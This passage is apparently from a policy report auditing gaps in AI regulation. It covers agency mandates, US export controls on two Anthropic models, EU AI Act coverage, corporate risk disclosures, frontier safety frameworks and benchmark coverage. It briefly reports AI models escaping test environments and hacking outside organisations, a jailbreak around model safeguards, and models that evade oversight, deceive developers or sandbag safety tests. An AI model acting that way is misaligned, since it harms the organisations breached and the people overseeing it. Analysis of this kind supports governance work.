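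Nearly all of the top scores in the matrix, which require enforcement, belong to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. The AI Act still averages only 1.3 for risks involving alignment and human control, and 0.5 for security and conflict, because it has strong provisions on some risks and little on others. Its low score on conflict is partly due to its exemption for AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. European governments may have other rules for their armed forces.

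Alignment and control is the best covered of the post's eight risk domains, with an average of 1.04. In the US federal study, only 38 documents mention AI systems pursuing their own goals. The categories aren't identical, but much of the difference probably comes from the choice of documents. The post covers instruments selected for their relevance to the most capable models, and these instruments are the most likely to discuss losing control of AI. The federal corpus includes documents on defense logistics and flood research.

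Both studies found that economic risks get little coverage. They used different documents and scoring rules, so their agreement makes the finding more credible than either study could alone. The post still depends on one person's judgment, but the scores and the passages behind them are public, so others can check them.

No comparable audit seems to exist for British or Chinese rules alone. AGORA includes some documents from the Chinese central government, and Georgetown plans to add more. Until the collection is systematic, a risk missing from those documents may still appear in Chinese rules that AGORA doesn't yet include.

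## Checking agency mandates and existing legal powers

A regulator can have power over an AI risk even if none of its rules mention AI. AGORA leaves out general laws, so an audit of its documents would miss many of these powers. Another way to audit governments is to start with a harm and ask who could lawfully act on it.

US law makes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines, propellers and appliances. CSET researchers point out in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that this authority applies whether or not the aircraft carries AI. A coder scoring that law against a catalog of AI risks would probably give it a 1 on every risk.

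### How a mandate audit works

A mandate audit needs a more specific harm than a catalog category provides. "Lack of robustness" is too broad, because the answer depends on who gets hurt and what hurts them. "An AI system that helps land passenger jets misreads its sensors in heavy rain" is specific enough. The auditor then works through five steps:

1. **List the bodies with jurisdiction.** For the jet, these would include the FAA and the courts, where injured passengers could sue.
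2. **Read their powers.** Some regulators can set standards, inspect a product or withdraw it. Others can only impose penalties after the harm.
3. **Check their staff.** A regulator with no one who understands machine learning may be unable to use the powers it has.
4. **Check the remedies.** An injured person may have a right to compensation but no practical way to prove what the AI system did.
5. **Record where no body can deal with the harm, and why.** A missing power may require a new law, while missing staff require a budget.

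A coverage matrix can't supply the reason in step 5, because a blank cell could mean that a regulator lacks the power to act, lacks the staff, or has both the power and the staff under a law that doesn't mention AI.

A 2019 executive order told US agencies to review their authority over uses of AI, and guidance in 2020 required them to identify the relevant statutes. The health department was apparently the only one to respond in detail, according to the Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Outside researchers have since done some of this review.

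### Aviation and critical infrastructure in the United States

*Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (2024), an aviation study from Georgetown's CSET, examines one agency, the FAA, in depth and offers a process that others can reuse. The researchers concluded that the FAA can already govern AI in air traffic control and on board aircraft, but that it needs to update its procedures for software assurance, testing, staff training, pilot licensing, cybersecurity and data management.

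Most of these look like gaps in how the FAA uses its authority, so the agency could probably close many of them without a new statute. They are still significant. Engineers usually check aircraft software by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement, which works poorly for a neural network that learned its behavior from data. CSET also names a talent shortage as one of two problems likely to affect AI safety work across the federal government.

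The FAA released its first roadmap for AI safety assurance in July 2024. According to Anas's *Global AI Governance in Aviation*, the agency plans to work within existing aviation requirements and introduce AI gradually. This fits CSET's conclusion that the basic authority already exists, though a roadmap doesn't close the gaps by itself.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined whether agencies had properly assessed the risks of AI to critical infrastructure, such as water and energy. Nine agencies were required to do this by January 2024. They produced 17 assessments covering 16 sectors and one subsector, according to *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2025), a summary by Poland's audit office, NIK.

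According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges DHS to Update AI Risk Assessment Guidance, Template*, GAO checked each assessment for six activities, including documenting a method, identifying uses of AI and potential risks, evaluating the level of risk, and identifying mitigations. Every agency submitted an assessment, but none fully addressed all six. GAO's original audit, *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024), attributes this partly to the Department of Homeland Security's guidance, which did not have agencies fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how likely one was.

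GAO found the weakness by checking whether the agencies had done what they were supposed to do. Counting documents would have missed it, because every sector had an AI risk assessment. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the assessments in January 2025, so a later auditor can't assume that agencies have kept them up to date.

### Legal scenarios in the United Kingdom and Australia

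Lawyers can also test the law with invented cases. The law firm AWO did this for the campaign group Connected by Data, which describes the work in *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge algorithmic harms?* Data protection law mainly gives rights to "data subjects," the people whose personal data an organization uses. AWO therefore examined whether equality, consumer, employment or public law would help people who are affected by an automated decision but are not data subjects. It used three situations, one involving a police force.

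AWO also analyzed harm scenarios for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The institute's report, *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), combined independent legal analysis with desk research, two expert roundtables and a national survey.

The two organizations later tested how existing law applies to AI assistants in four scenarios. In one, an assistant gradually reinforces a user's ideology until their political views become more intolerant. The harms include political manipulation, but it is hard to say which existing law the developer would have broken. An article in Tech Policy Press reports significant legal gaps in all four scenarios, partly because the UK has no AI-specific legislation. Where existing law does apply, it fits awkwardly and often gives people little protection in practice.

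MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* quotes a stronger conclusion, that the law in England and Wales provides "no meaningful protection" against such harms. The law failed in all four scenarios, which is useful evidence about those situations. It doesn't establish a failure rate for British law, because the researchers chose the scenarios and assistants are a hard case, since they can harm someone through months of ordinary conversation.

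Britain's general regulators still have some reach. After AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organizations in the summer of 2026, the country's data watchdog said it was monitoring developments closely (Reuters, *UK regulator says it is monitoring developments after rogue AI agent hacks*). An auditor could list the watchdog as a body with possible jurisdiction, but monitoring alone does not provide a remedy.

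In Australia, the policy group Good Ancestors relied more on expert opinion. For its "AI Legislation Stress Test" (2025), experts assessed five threats from AI and whether the government's current measures were adequate, according to *Horizon 2*, the group's submission to the government. This is quicker than analyzing every relevant statute, but a low adequacy rating doesn't by itself show which power a regulator lacks.

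According to the group's press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps*, existing regulators could deal with some risks if they had enough resources and coordination, but general-purpose AI also creates new risks that need new measures.

Australia has since decided against a separate AI act. Existing laws remain the foundation for regulating AI, and regulators stay responsible for harms in their own areas, according to *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government is also setting up an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise those regulators. The institute should help where regulators lack expertise, but it can't give them legal powers they don't have.

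Some new powers may follow. An article on MP Kate Chaney's website (2026) reports that six ministers promised, without giving a date, to legislate a digital duty of care for AI companies, stronger privacy protections, and rules for automated decisions by federal agencies.

### Export controls on two AI models

In June 2026 the US government stopped public access to two of the most advanced AI models using a legal power that Congress had not written for AI safety. Researchers had pointed to that power two years earlier. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for existing laws that the government could use to track and license the most capable models. They concluded that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation, but LawAI, the institute that published the paper, lists the Defense Production Act and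 the Export Administration Regulations among the most promising existing powers.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. It encouraged developers to give the government early access to their models but expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing system, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including foreign employees of US companies, from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so it suspended both models for everyone. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) calls this a de facto global shutdown.

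The government was concerned about a "jailbreak," a way around the safeguards in Fable 5. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that other models on the market posed the same risks.

On June 26 the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions less than three weeks after imposing them (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

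An auditor who counted AI documents in early June would have found an order that disclaims licensing and concluded that no one in the federal government could make a developer withdraw a model. Reading Bullock and colleagues would have shown the auditor where to look for such a power. This is probably the best example so far of a mandate audit finding coverage that a document count would miss.

It is less clear that the power was lawful. Under the export rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that a chatbot user has only potential access to output that does not exist yet, and that Commerce's export office has said potential access is not enough. The department could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would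 have created a category for model weights, the numbers that make up a model. Lawfare describes the episode as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The power was also poorly suited to the danger. A ban based on nationality would not stop an American from using the jailbreak. The order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users, so a company with better identity checks could have kept the model available to Americans. Phillips-Robins, a critic quoted by Gizmodo, said that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products."

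A mandate audit should therefore record whether a power exists, what would trigger it, and what standard would govern its use. The last two are still missing for the US system. The Center for American Progress argues that the June controls turned a voluntary framework into de facto licensing. The administration had not published that framework when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it in October.

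### The EU AI Act and escaped AI agents

The European Union has the opposite problem, because a law written for AI may not cover some of the most dangerous uses of AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a model had gained access to three outside organizations during testing, and Google later disclosed a similar incident involving three companies.

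The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. But Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes in its analysis of the Act, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers interviewed about the hacking incidents argued that the Act therefore does not cover such testing.

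The European Commission disagrees. It told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model," starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, sees no clear consensus. He said the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market, which fit poorly when an unreleased model enters a real company's systems.

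Whether the exemption applies depends largely on which model was involved and how its developer was using it. The exemption covers only the period before release or use, so it gives little protection to a company testing a model already on the market. However, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such models may still fall under the Act. Apollo Research also reads the exemption as ending when a company starts using a system internally, though it is uncertain about general-purpose models. On that reading, regulators would have to decide whether OpenAI was still testing its model or had already begun using it.

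The duty to report incidents is also uncertain. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape, in May.

The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2. It can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But withdrawal does little about a model that was never put on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also shut down one model and say it was using another. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead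 negotiator on the Act, says the office still needs more resources and technical expertise.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and could open formal investigations in December or January. Those investigations could test the Commission's own reading of the law. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk, even with the research exemption. MLex (2026) reported in September that some lawmakers and legal experts had asked whether the Act needs an update to cover testing.

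A coverage matrix probably wouldn't show this problem. The extra duties for the most powerful models are in Chapter V of the Act, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes, far from the exemption in Article 2. A coder who finds an enforceable duty to control a risk will give the Act a high score for it, even if the duty doesn't apply when the risk is greatest.

### Costs and errors compared with document counting

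A mandate audit covers far fewer cases than a document count. CSET examined one agency, and the British study of assistants used four scenarios. Testing one scenario for each of MIT's 24 risks in each of Hung and colleagues' 14 sectors would require 336 scenarios. If each took a lawyer two days, the work would take 672 days, or about three working years, for a single country.

Auditors have to choose a few cases, and the choice can decide the result. An auditor who wanted a particular result could pick harms that fall between two regulators to find gaps, or pick aviation to show that existing law is enough. Auditors can reduce this problem by choosing cases before reading the law or by drawing them from past incidents.

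Coders may disagree about whether a paragraph mentions a risk, but checking legal powers adds another source of error because court rulings can change those powers after they have been coded. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court decisions leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download. A list of agency powers drawn up before those decisions could now overstate what agencies can do.

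Auditors can have two lawyers assess each scenario independently and report how often they agree, as is done in document coding. They should also separate settled powers, such as the FAA's authority over aircraft, from disputed ones, such as the use of export controls on a chatbot, instead of marking both as "covered."

A mandate audit can also overstate coverage by counting powers that no one uses. The Export Administration Regulations were already available in 2025, but the government first used them to restrict access to a model in June 2026.

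It makes sense to use the faster method to decide where to apply the slower one. For multi-agent risks, a lawyer could check whether financial regulators have the power and staff to intervene when automated trading systems trigger each other. Checking three scenarios for each of the five least-mentioned risks would take about 30 days at the same pace and would show which low counts reflect a lack of legal protection.

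## What companies and AI developers say about risks

Regulators depend on companies to find and manage the risks of their own AI systems. Outsiders can rarely see whether companies do this, so auditors study what they publish. In October 2026, Saeri and colleagues reported how many of the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge each of the 24 risks in the MIT repository.

### How the company study worked

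The researchers ranked companies by market value on December 15, 2025. They took the largest 100 and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. In their estimates for the largest 1,000, each randomly drawn company counts nine times, because those 100 represent 900.

For example, 41 of the largest 100 acknowledged discrimination. The published estimate implies that 16 of the other 100 did too:

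(41 + 9 × 16) ÷ 1,000 = 18.5%

The 539 documents include an annual report from every company, along with sustainability reports, AI principles and corporate policies. The researchers searched each company's website and kept up to 80 results, then had AI agents look for documents elsewhere. A person chose the final documents from about 14,000 results. In June 2026 the researchers emailed the companies to ask for corrections and missing documents. The email reached 173 companies, and 16 replied.

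GPT-5.2 and the human reviewers gave a company credit for a risk if any document contained a single statement about that risk, so the test is easy to pass.

### What the 200 companies acknowledged

Even so, 32 of the largest 100 companies acknowledged no AI risk. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, with a 95% range of 54% to 70%. The estimated 38% that acknowledged at least one is close to Jaworski and Sutton's figure of 41.2% for UK annual reports.

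The last column of the table covers the 13 companies among the largest 100 that develop general-purpose AI, such as Google, Meta and Alibaba.

| Risk | Largest 100 | Largest 1,000 (estimate) | 13 general-purpose AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 41% | 18.5% | 85% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 35% | 16.1% | 62% |
| Fraud and targeted manipulation | 29% | 11.0% | 46% |
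| Loss of privacy | 26% | 11.6% | 69% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 25% | 10.6% | 69% |
| Lack of transparency | 19% | 7.3% | 23% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 18% | 3.6% | 46% |
| False or misleading information | 16% | 8.8% | 46% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 6.1% | 54% |
| Security flaws and attacks | 15% | 2.4% | 69% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 12% | 3.9% | 46% |
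| Toxic content | 9% | 1.8% | 54% |
| Governance failure | 7% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6% | 1.5% | 23% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 4% | 1.3% | 15% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% | 15% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0.4% | 31% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 3% | 3.0% | 8% |
| AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | 2% | 0.2% | 15% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 0.1% | 8% |
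| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Loss of a shared reality | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first five risks make up 53% of all acknowledgements by the largest 100 companies. The zeros in the middle column come from a sample, so up to 2.7% of the largest 1,000 companies could still acknowledge those risks.

Technology companies account for much of the total. Companies in the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and web search, acknowledged an average of 7.1 risks, compared with 2.9 for banks and insurers and 0.6 for a mixed group of manufacturing, mining and construction companies. Without its seven developers of general-purpose AI, the information sector would average 4.8, which is still the highest.

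Many of the acknowledgements are about harm to the company itself. PepsiCo and T-Mobile count toward "cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" because they warn that hackers may use AI against them. JPMorgan Chase and Coinbase count toward fraud because criminals may use AI to fake identities. Other companies count toward the same rows because their own products could help an attacker. Google and Microsoft, for example, discuss whether their models could assist a cyberattack.

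The figure for the devaluation of human effort is especially easy to misread, because four of the five companies Saeri and colleagues quote under this heading (Apple, Disney, L'Oréal and Qualcomm) discuss copyright or other intellectual property. They worry about who owns work made with AI, or whether they might infringe someone else's rights. Only Itochu, a Japanese trading company, describes harm to creative workers, namely performers whose voices AI imitates. If the other acknowledgements are similar, few of the companies counted are concerned about AI's effect on artists.

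Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and leave out risks to the public. US rules for annual reports probably encourage this, because they require companies to list the risks that matter to investors, and 89 of the 200 companies are based in the United States. An auditor could test the idea by coding whether each statement concerns harm to the company or harm the company might cause.

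The same incentive could explain why none of the largest 100 companies acknowledged power centralization or competitive dynamics, although experts rated both among the most severe risks. A leading AI company that warned about concentrated power would be warning about a danger of its own success. Wolters Kluwer, an information and software company, was the only company in the whole sample to acknowledge competitive dynamics. It wrote that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive. The 0.9% in the table comes from counting that one company nine times.

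### Missing developers and missing documents

Of the 13 developers, 11 acknowledged discrimination, but only Google and IBM acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of the people who build or use it. With only 13 developers, each accounts for about eight percentage points.

The sample includes only companies that were listed on a stock exchange, so it leaves out some of the most important developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their absence affects the zeros as well as the small percentages. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) clearly acknowledges competitive dynamics, warning that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

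Anthropic and OpenAI have written about misalignment too. Adding them to the 13 would raise misalignment's share from 15% to 27% (four of 15). Discrimination's share would still be at least 73%, so the gap between the two would narrow but remain.

Saeri and colleagues also excluded model cards, which developers publish about individual models, because they wanted to study how companies govern AI as a whole. But developers use model cards to report on some of the risks that look neglected in the table. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Meta and Google DeepMind among the developers that publish tests of their models' hacking abilities in model cards or evaluation reports. Excluding model cards probably lowers the figures for developers much more than those for banks or food companies.

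The keyword search that picked out passages for coding included the terms "AI" and "artificial intelligence" as well as specific phrases such as "AI monopoly." The software extracted the text around every match, so it could pick up a statement about concentrated power without a specific phrase if the company mentioned AI nearby. The search would miss a company that wrote only about "algorithms" or "self-driving cars."

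Language may be a bigger problem, because the website searches used English words although 26 of the companies are headquartered in China and 11 in Japan. The collection contains only seven Chinese-language documents, which a fluent reader searched by hand. Some companies may have acknowledged risks in documents that the researchers did not find.

The documents also go out of date quickly. The researchers quote the May 2024 version of Google's safety framework, in which Google said it might later need to add protection against misaligned AI. Google has since added it. This doesn't change Google's score, but relying on an older document could mean missing another company's new acknowledgement of a risk.

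### Which risks the safety frameworks cover

Google's framework is a frontier safety framework, a type of document that deals mainly with severe risks. In these documents, developers of highly capable models describe the dangers they test for, the results that would cause concern, and how they would respond. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy.

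The next table shows the main risks in each framework. It follows METR's comparison from December 2025, except that the row for Anthropic uses the version of its framework that took effect in July 2026.

| Developer | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research | Manipulation | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
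| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Malware | No | No | No |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploratory | Exploratory |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Self-replication only |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Only as an aid to other abilities | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Naver | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
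| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Under research |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Eleven of the 12 frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons, and ten cover cyberattacks if Cohere's entry on malware counts. Six cover automated AI research, four cover misalignment or loss of control (including Google's exploratory approach), and two cover manipulation.

None of the companies' frameworks lists loss of privacy, job losses, environmental harm or emotional dependence on chatbots among its main risks. OpenAI's framework comes closest to covering multi-agent risks, with a research topic that includes a model colluding with the models that oversee it. Companies acknowledge discrimination more often than any other risk in their other documents, but only the frameworks from Cohere and NVIDIA include it.

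The ranking of risks by coverage can almost reverse depending on which of a developer's documents an auditor reads. General policies contain a lot about discrimination and little about weapons, and the opposite is true of safety frameworks.

A gap analysis also depends on which version of a policy it uses. Anthropic's earlier policy treated cyberattacks as a subject for further investigation and had no threshold for misalignment. The current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. An auditor who relied on METR's older table would therefore get two of the five entries for Anthropic wrong.

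### What a "yes" can mean

METR found that nine of the 12 developers set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which they would need stronger protections. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA do not. Developers that set thresholds for the same risk can set them at very different levels.

A model reaches OpenAI's first threshold for automated AI research when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold is reached when a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. A model could therefore pass OpenAI's threshold long before Anthropic's.

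The differences are even larger for loss of control. Google describes a model that can reason about its situation and evade oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that it would undermine human control. xAI aims for a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure, so a model that lies 40% of the time would satisfy its threshold. Both developers still get credit for this risk in the table.

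Ratings such as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* measure how well developers organize their safety work, rather than which risks that work covers. A developer could have excellent committees and internal audits but apply them to only two risks. G42's framework, for example, covers only biological threats and cyberattacks.

### What the EU Code and California law require

Two sets of rules now affect which risks developers cover. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to assess four specified risks and define measurable risk levels for each. They must also look for other large-scale risks from their models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk.

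| Risk | Developers' frameworks | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 of 12 | Specified | Included |
| Cyberattacks | 10 of 12 | Specified | Included if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Automated AI research | 6 of 12 | Part of loss of control | Not named |
| Misalignment or loss of control | 4 of 12 | Specified | Included if the AI evades control |
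| Manipulation | 2 of 12 | Specified | Not named |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Chatbot harms to hundreds of users one at a time would not qualify, and neither would a gradual loss of jobs.

The EU Code is broader than most of the companies' frameworks, especially on manipulation. But the overlap between the rules and the frameworks is weak evidence that both contain the right risks, because the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI. If the first companies to write frameworks overlooked a risk, legislators could easily have overlooked it too.

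Regulation also influences what companies publish. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets the California and EU requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU Code specifies. OpenAI's original framework still has no main category for manipulation or loss of control. An auditor who read only the original would report two gaps that OpenAI addresses, at least on paper, in the second document.

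### A gap or a division of labor?

Developers say they keep these frameworks narrow on purpose. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, which announced the 2025 version, described a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most." OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

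The requirement that a danger be measurable is the hardest to defend as a way of setting priorities, because a risk can be severe before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts several such risks, including models that deliberately do badly on safety tests or undermine their own safeguards, in a separate category for research. It acknowledges that these need work now, so the category is partly a list of gaps that OpenAI has found in its own framework.

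The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that only the framework's cybersecurity category triggers OpenAI's safeguards against misaligned models. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving its developers might not trigger them.

Anthropic's main reason is that it wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. For other concerns, it refers readers to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and it handles additional legal requirements in separate documents. The difference in scope can be large. An autonomous cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage would be catastrophic under SB 53 but probably not under Anthropic's definition.

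Covering different risks in separate documents is reasonable if the other documents are comparably thorough, but the policy covers catastrophic risks much more closely. Anthropic promises a report on them every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and has a process for staff to report violations. The policy contains no similar commitment on emotional dependence or discrimination, so an auditor would have to check whether Anthropic's other policies do.

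Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine each company as a whole. Besides misuse, unintended behavior and information security, the auditors would cover "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm. A company could still limit its own framework to catastrophic risks, but the auditors would check how it handles the rest.

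The division of labor is least convincing for the concentration of power. Anthropic's policy mentions disruption to the global balance of power in its threshold for automated research. It also recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models, but this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone.

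The largest companies do not acknowledge this risk, and federal documents rarely mention it. Competition authorities may have some of the powers needed to address it, and an auditor could check this by examining their mandates. Unless they or another institution can act, the narrow scope of the frameworks leaves a gap.

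## Gaps in evaluations, research and grants

Developers' safety policies depend on tests to show when a model has become dangerous. Two large audits of which risks the tests cover gave nearly opposite answers. Prandi and colleagues found tens of thousands of test questions about bias and almost none about dangerous abilities. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, found that developers report little about bias, and less than they used to. Both findings can be true, because the first audit counted test questions and the second looked at what developers report.

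### What six benchmarks test

The EU Code lists 13 capabilities and nine "propensities," which are ways a model tends to behave. Prandi and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each benchmark question with the categories it tests, out of these 22. A question could count toward several categories or none.

To check Gemini's labels, five researchers labeled a sample of 597 questions. Gemini's labels matched theirs more closely than those of two other models, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. At least two researchers independently labeled about 120 of the questions, but the paper gives no figure for how closely the researchers agreed. The sample was also too small to test Gemini on rare categories. Gemini labeled only 17 of the 194,955 questions as being about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so a random sample of 597 would probably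 include none.

The table shows the main results from the paper's breakdown by benchmark, which differs slightly from its summary totals. For the last column, Prandi and colleagues calculated each category's share of each benchmark and averaged the six shares, so that the largest benchmark would not dominate.

| Category | Questions | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 106,680 | 61.6% |
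| Discriminatory bias | 55,831 | 17.2% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,058 | 31.2% |
| Tendency to use abilities harmfully | 1,852 | 12.3% |
| Misalignment with human intent | 824 | 0.2% |
| Manipulation and deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive hacking | 31 | 0.02% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 | under 0.01% |
| Autonomy | 5 | under 0.01% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
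| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Collusion with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

Prandi and colleagues describe the 61.6% as a share of the questions relevant to the regulation, but their counts give that figure only as a share of all questions.

Some of the large counts are weak evidence that safety is being tested. Gemini classified factual questions as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer is false information, so most of MMLU, a collection of school and professional exam questions, falls in that category. Prandi and colleagues point out that the misalignment questions are mostly philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. A model can answer them correctly and still act against its user's wishes.

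The count for harmful use looks like a coding error. All 1,852 questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. Gemini also labeled exactly 1,852 of that benchmark's questions as tests of hallucination, so it probably gave the same group of labels to the same questions. One is a puzzle about pushing a boulder across a grid. Questions like that seem unlikely to show whether a model tends to do harm, so the true count may be close to zero.

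Prandi and colleagues also combined the categories into the Code's four main risks. They report 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, compared with 1.7% for weapons, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. But the manipulation figure includes all the questions on hallucination, bias and several other categories, and counts a question once for each label it has. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test manipulation itself, so by that narrower measure none of the four risks is well covered.

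### What developers report about social impacts

Reuel and colleagues studied published results, not the contents of tests. They examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards, mostly from outsiders. They scored each source on social impacts from 0 to 3:

- 0 if it reports no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "We check for X";
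- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method;
- 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring, using adjusted rules for financial and environmental costs. Two volunteers independently scored each of 390 items and gave the same score 85% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the release reports and 0.83 for the later sources, which is good agreement for a four-level scale.

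Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. That comparison exaggerates how much more thorough the third parties are, because omissions lower only the developers' average. Each developer's release report is scored on all seven impacts, with a zero for any it leaves out, while a third-party study is scored only on the impacts it evaluates.

The next table separates the two for the release reports. The depth scores combine the published quarterly averages with the number of reports that address each impact.

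| Social impact | Release reports that address it | Average score when they do | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.8 | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 1.2 | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 1.6 | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 2.0 | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 2.1 | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 1.6 | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labelers and moderators | 8% | 1.5 | 0 |

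Release reports score an average of 1.7 on the impacts they address. Outside evaluators still explain their evaluations better, but about half of the difference in scores comes from developers leaving impacts out.

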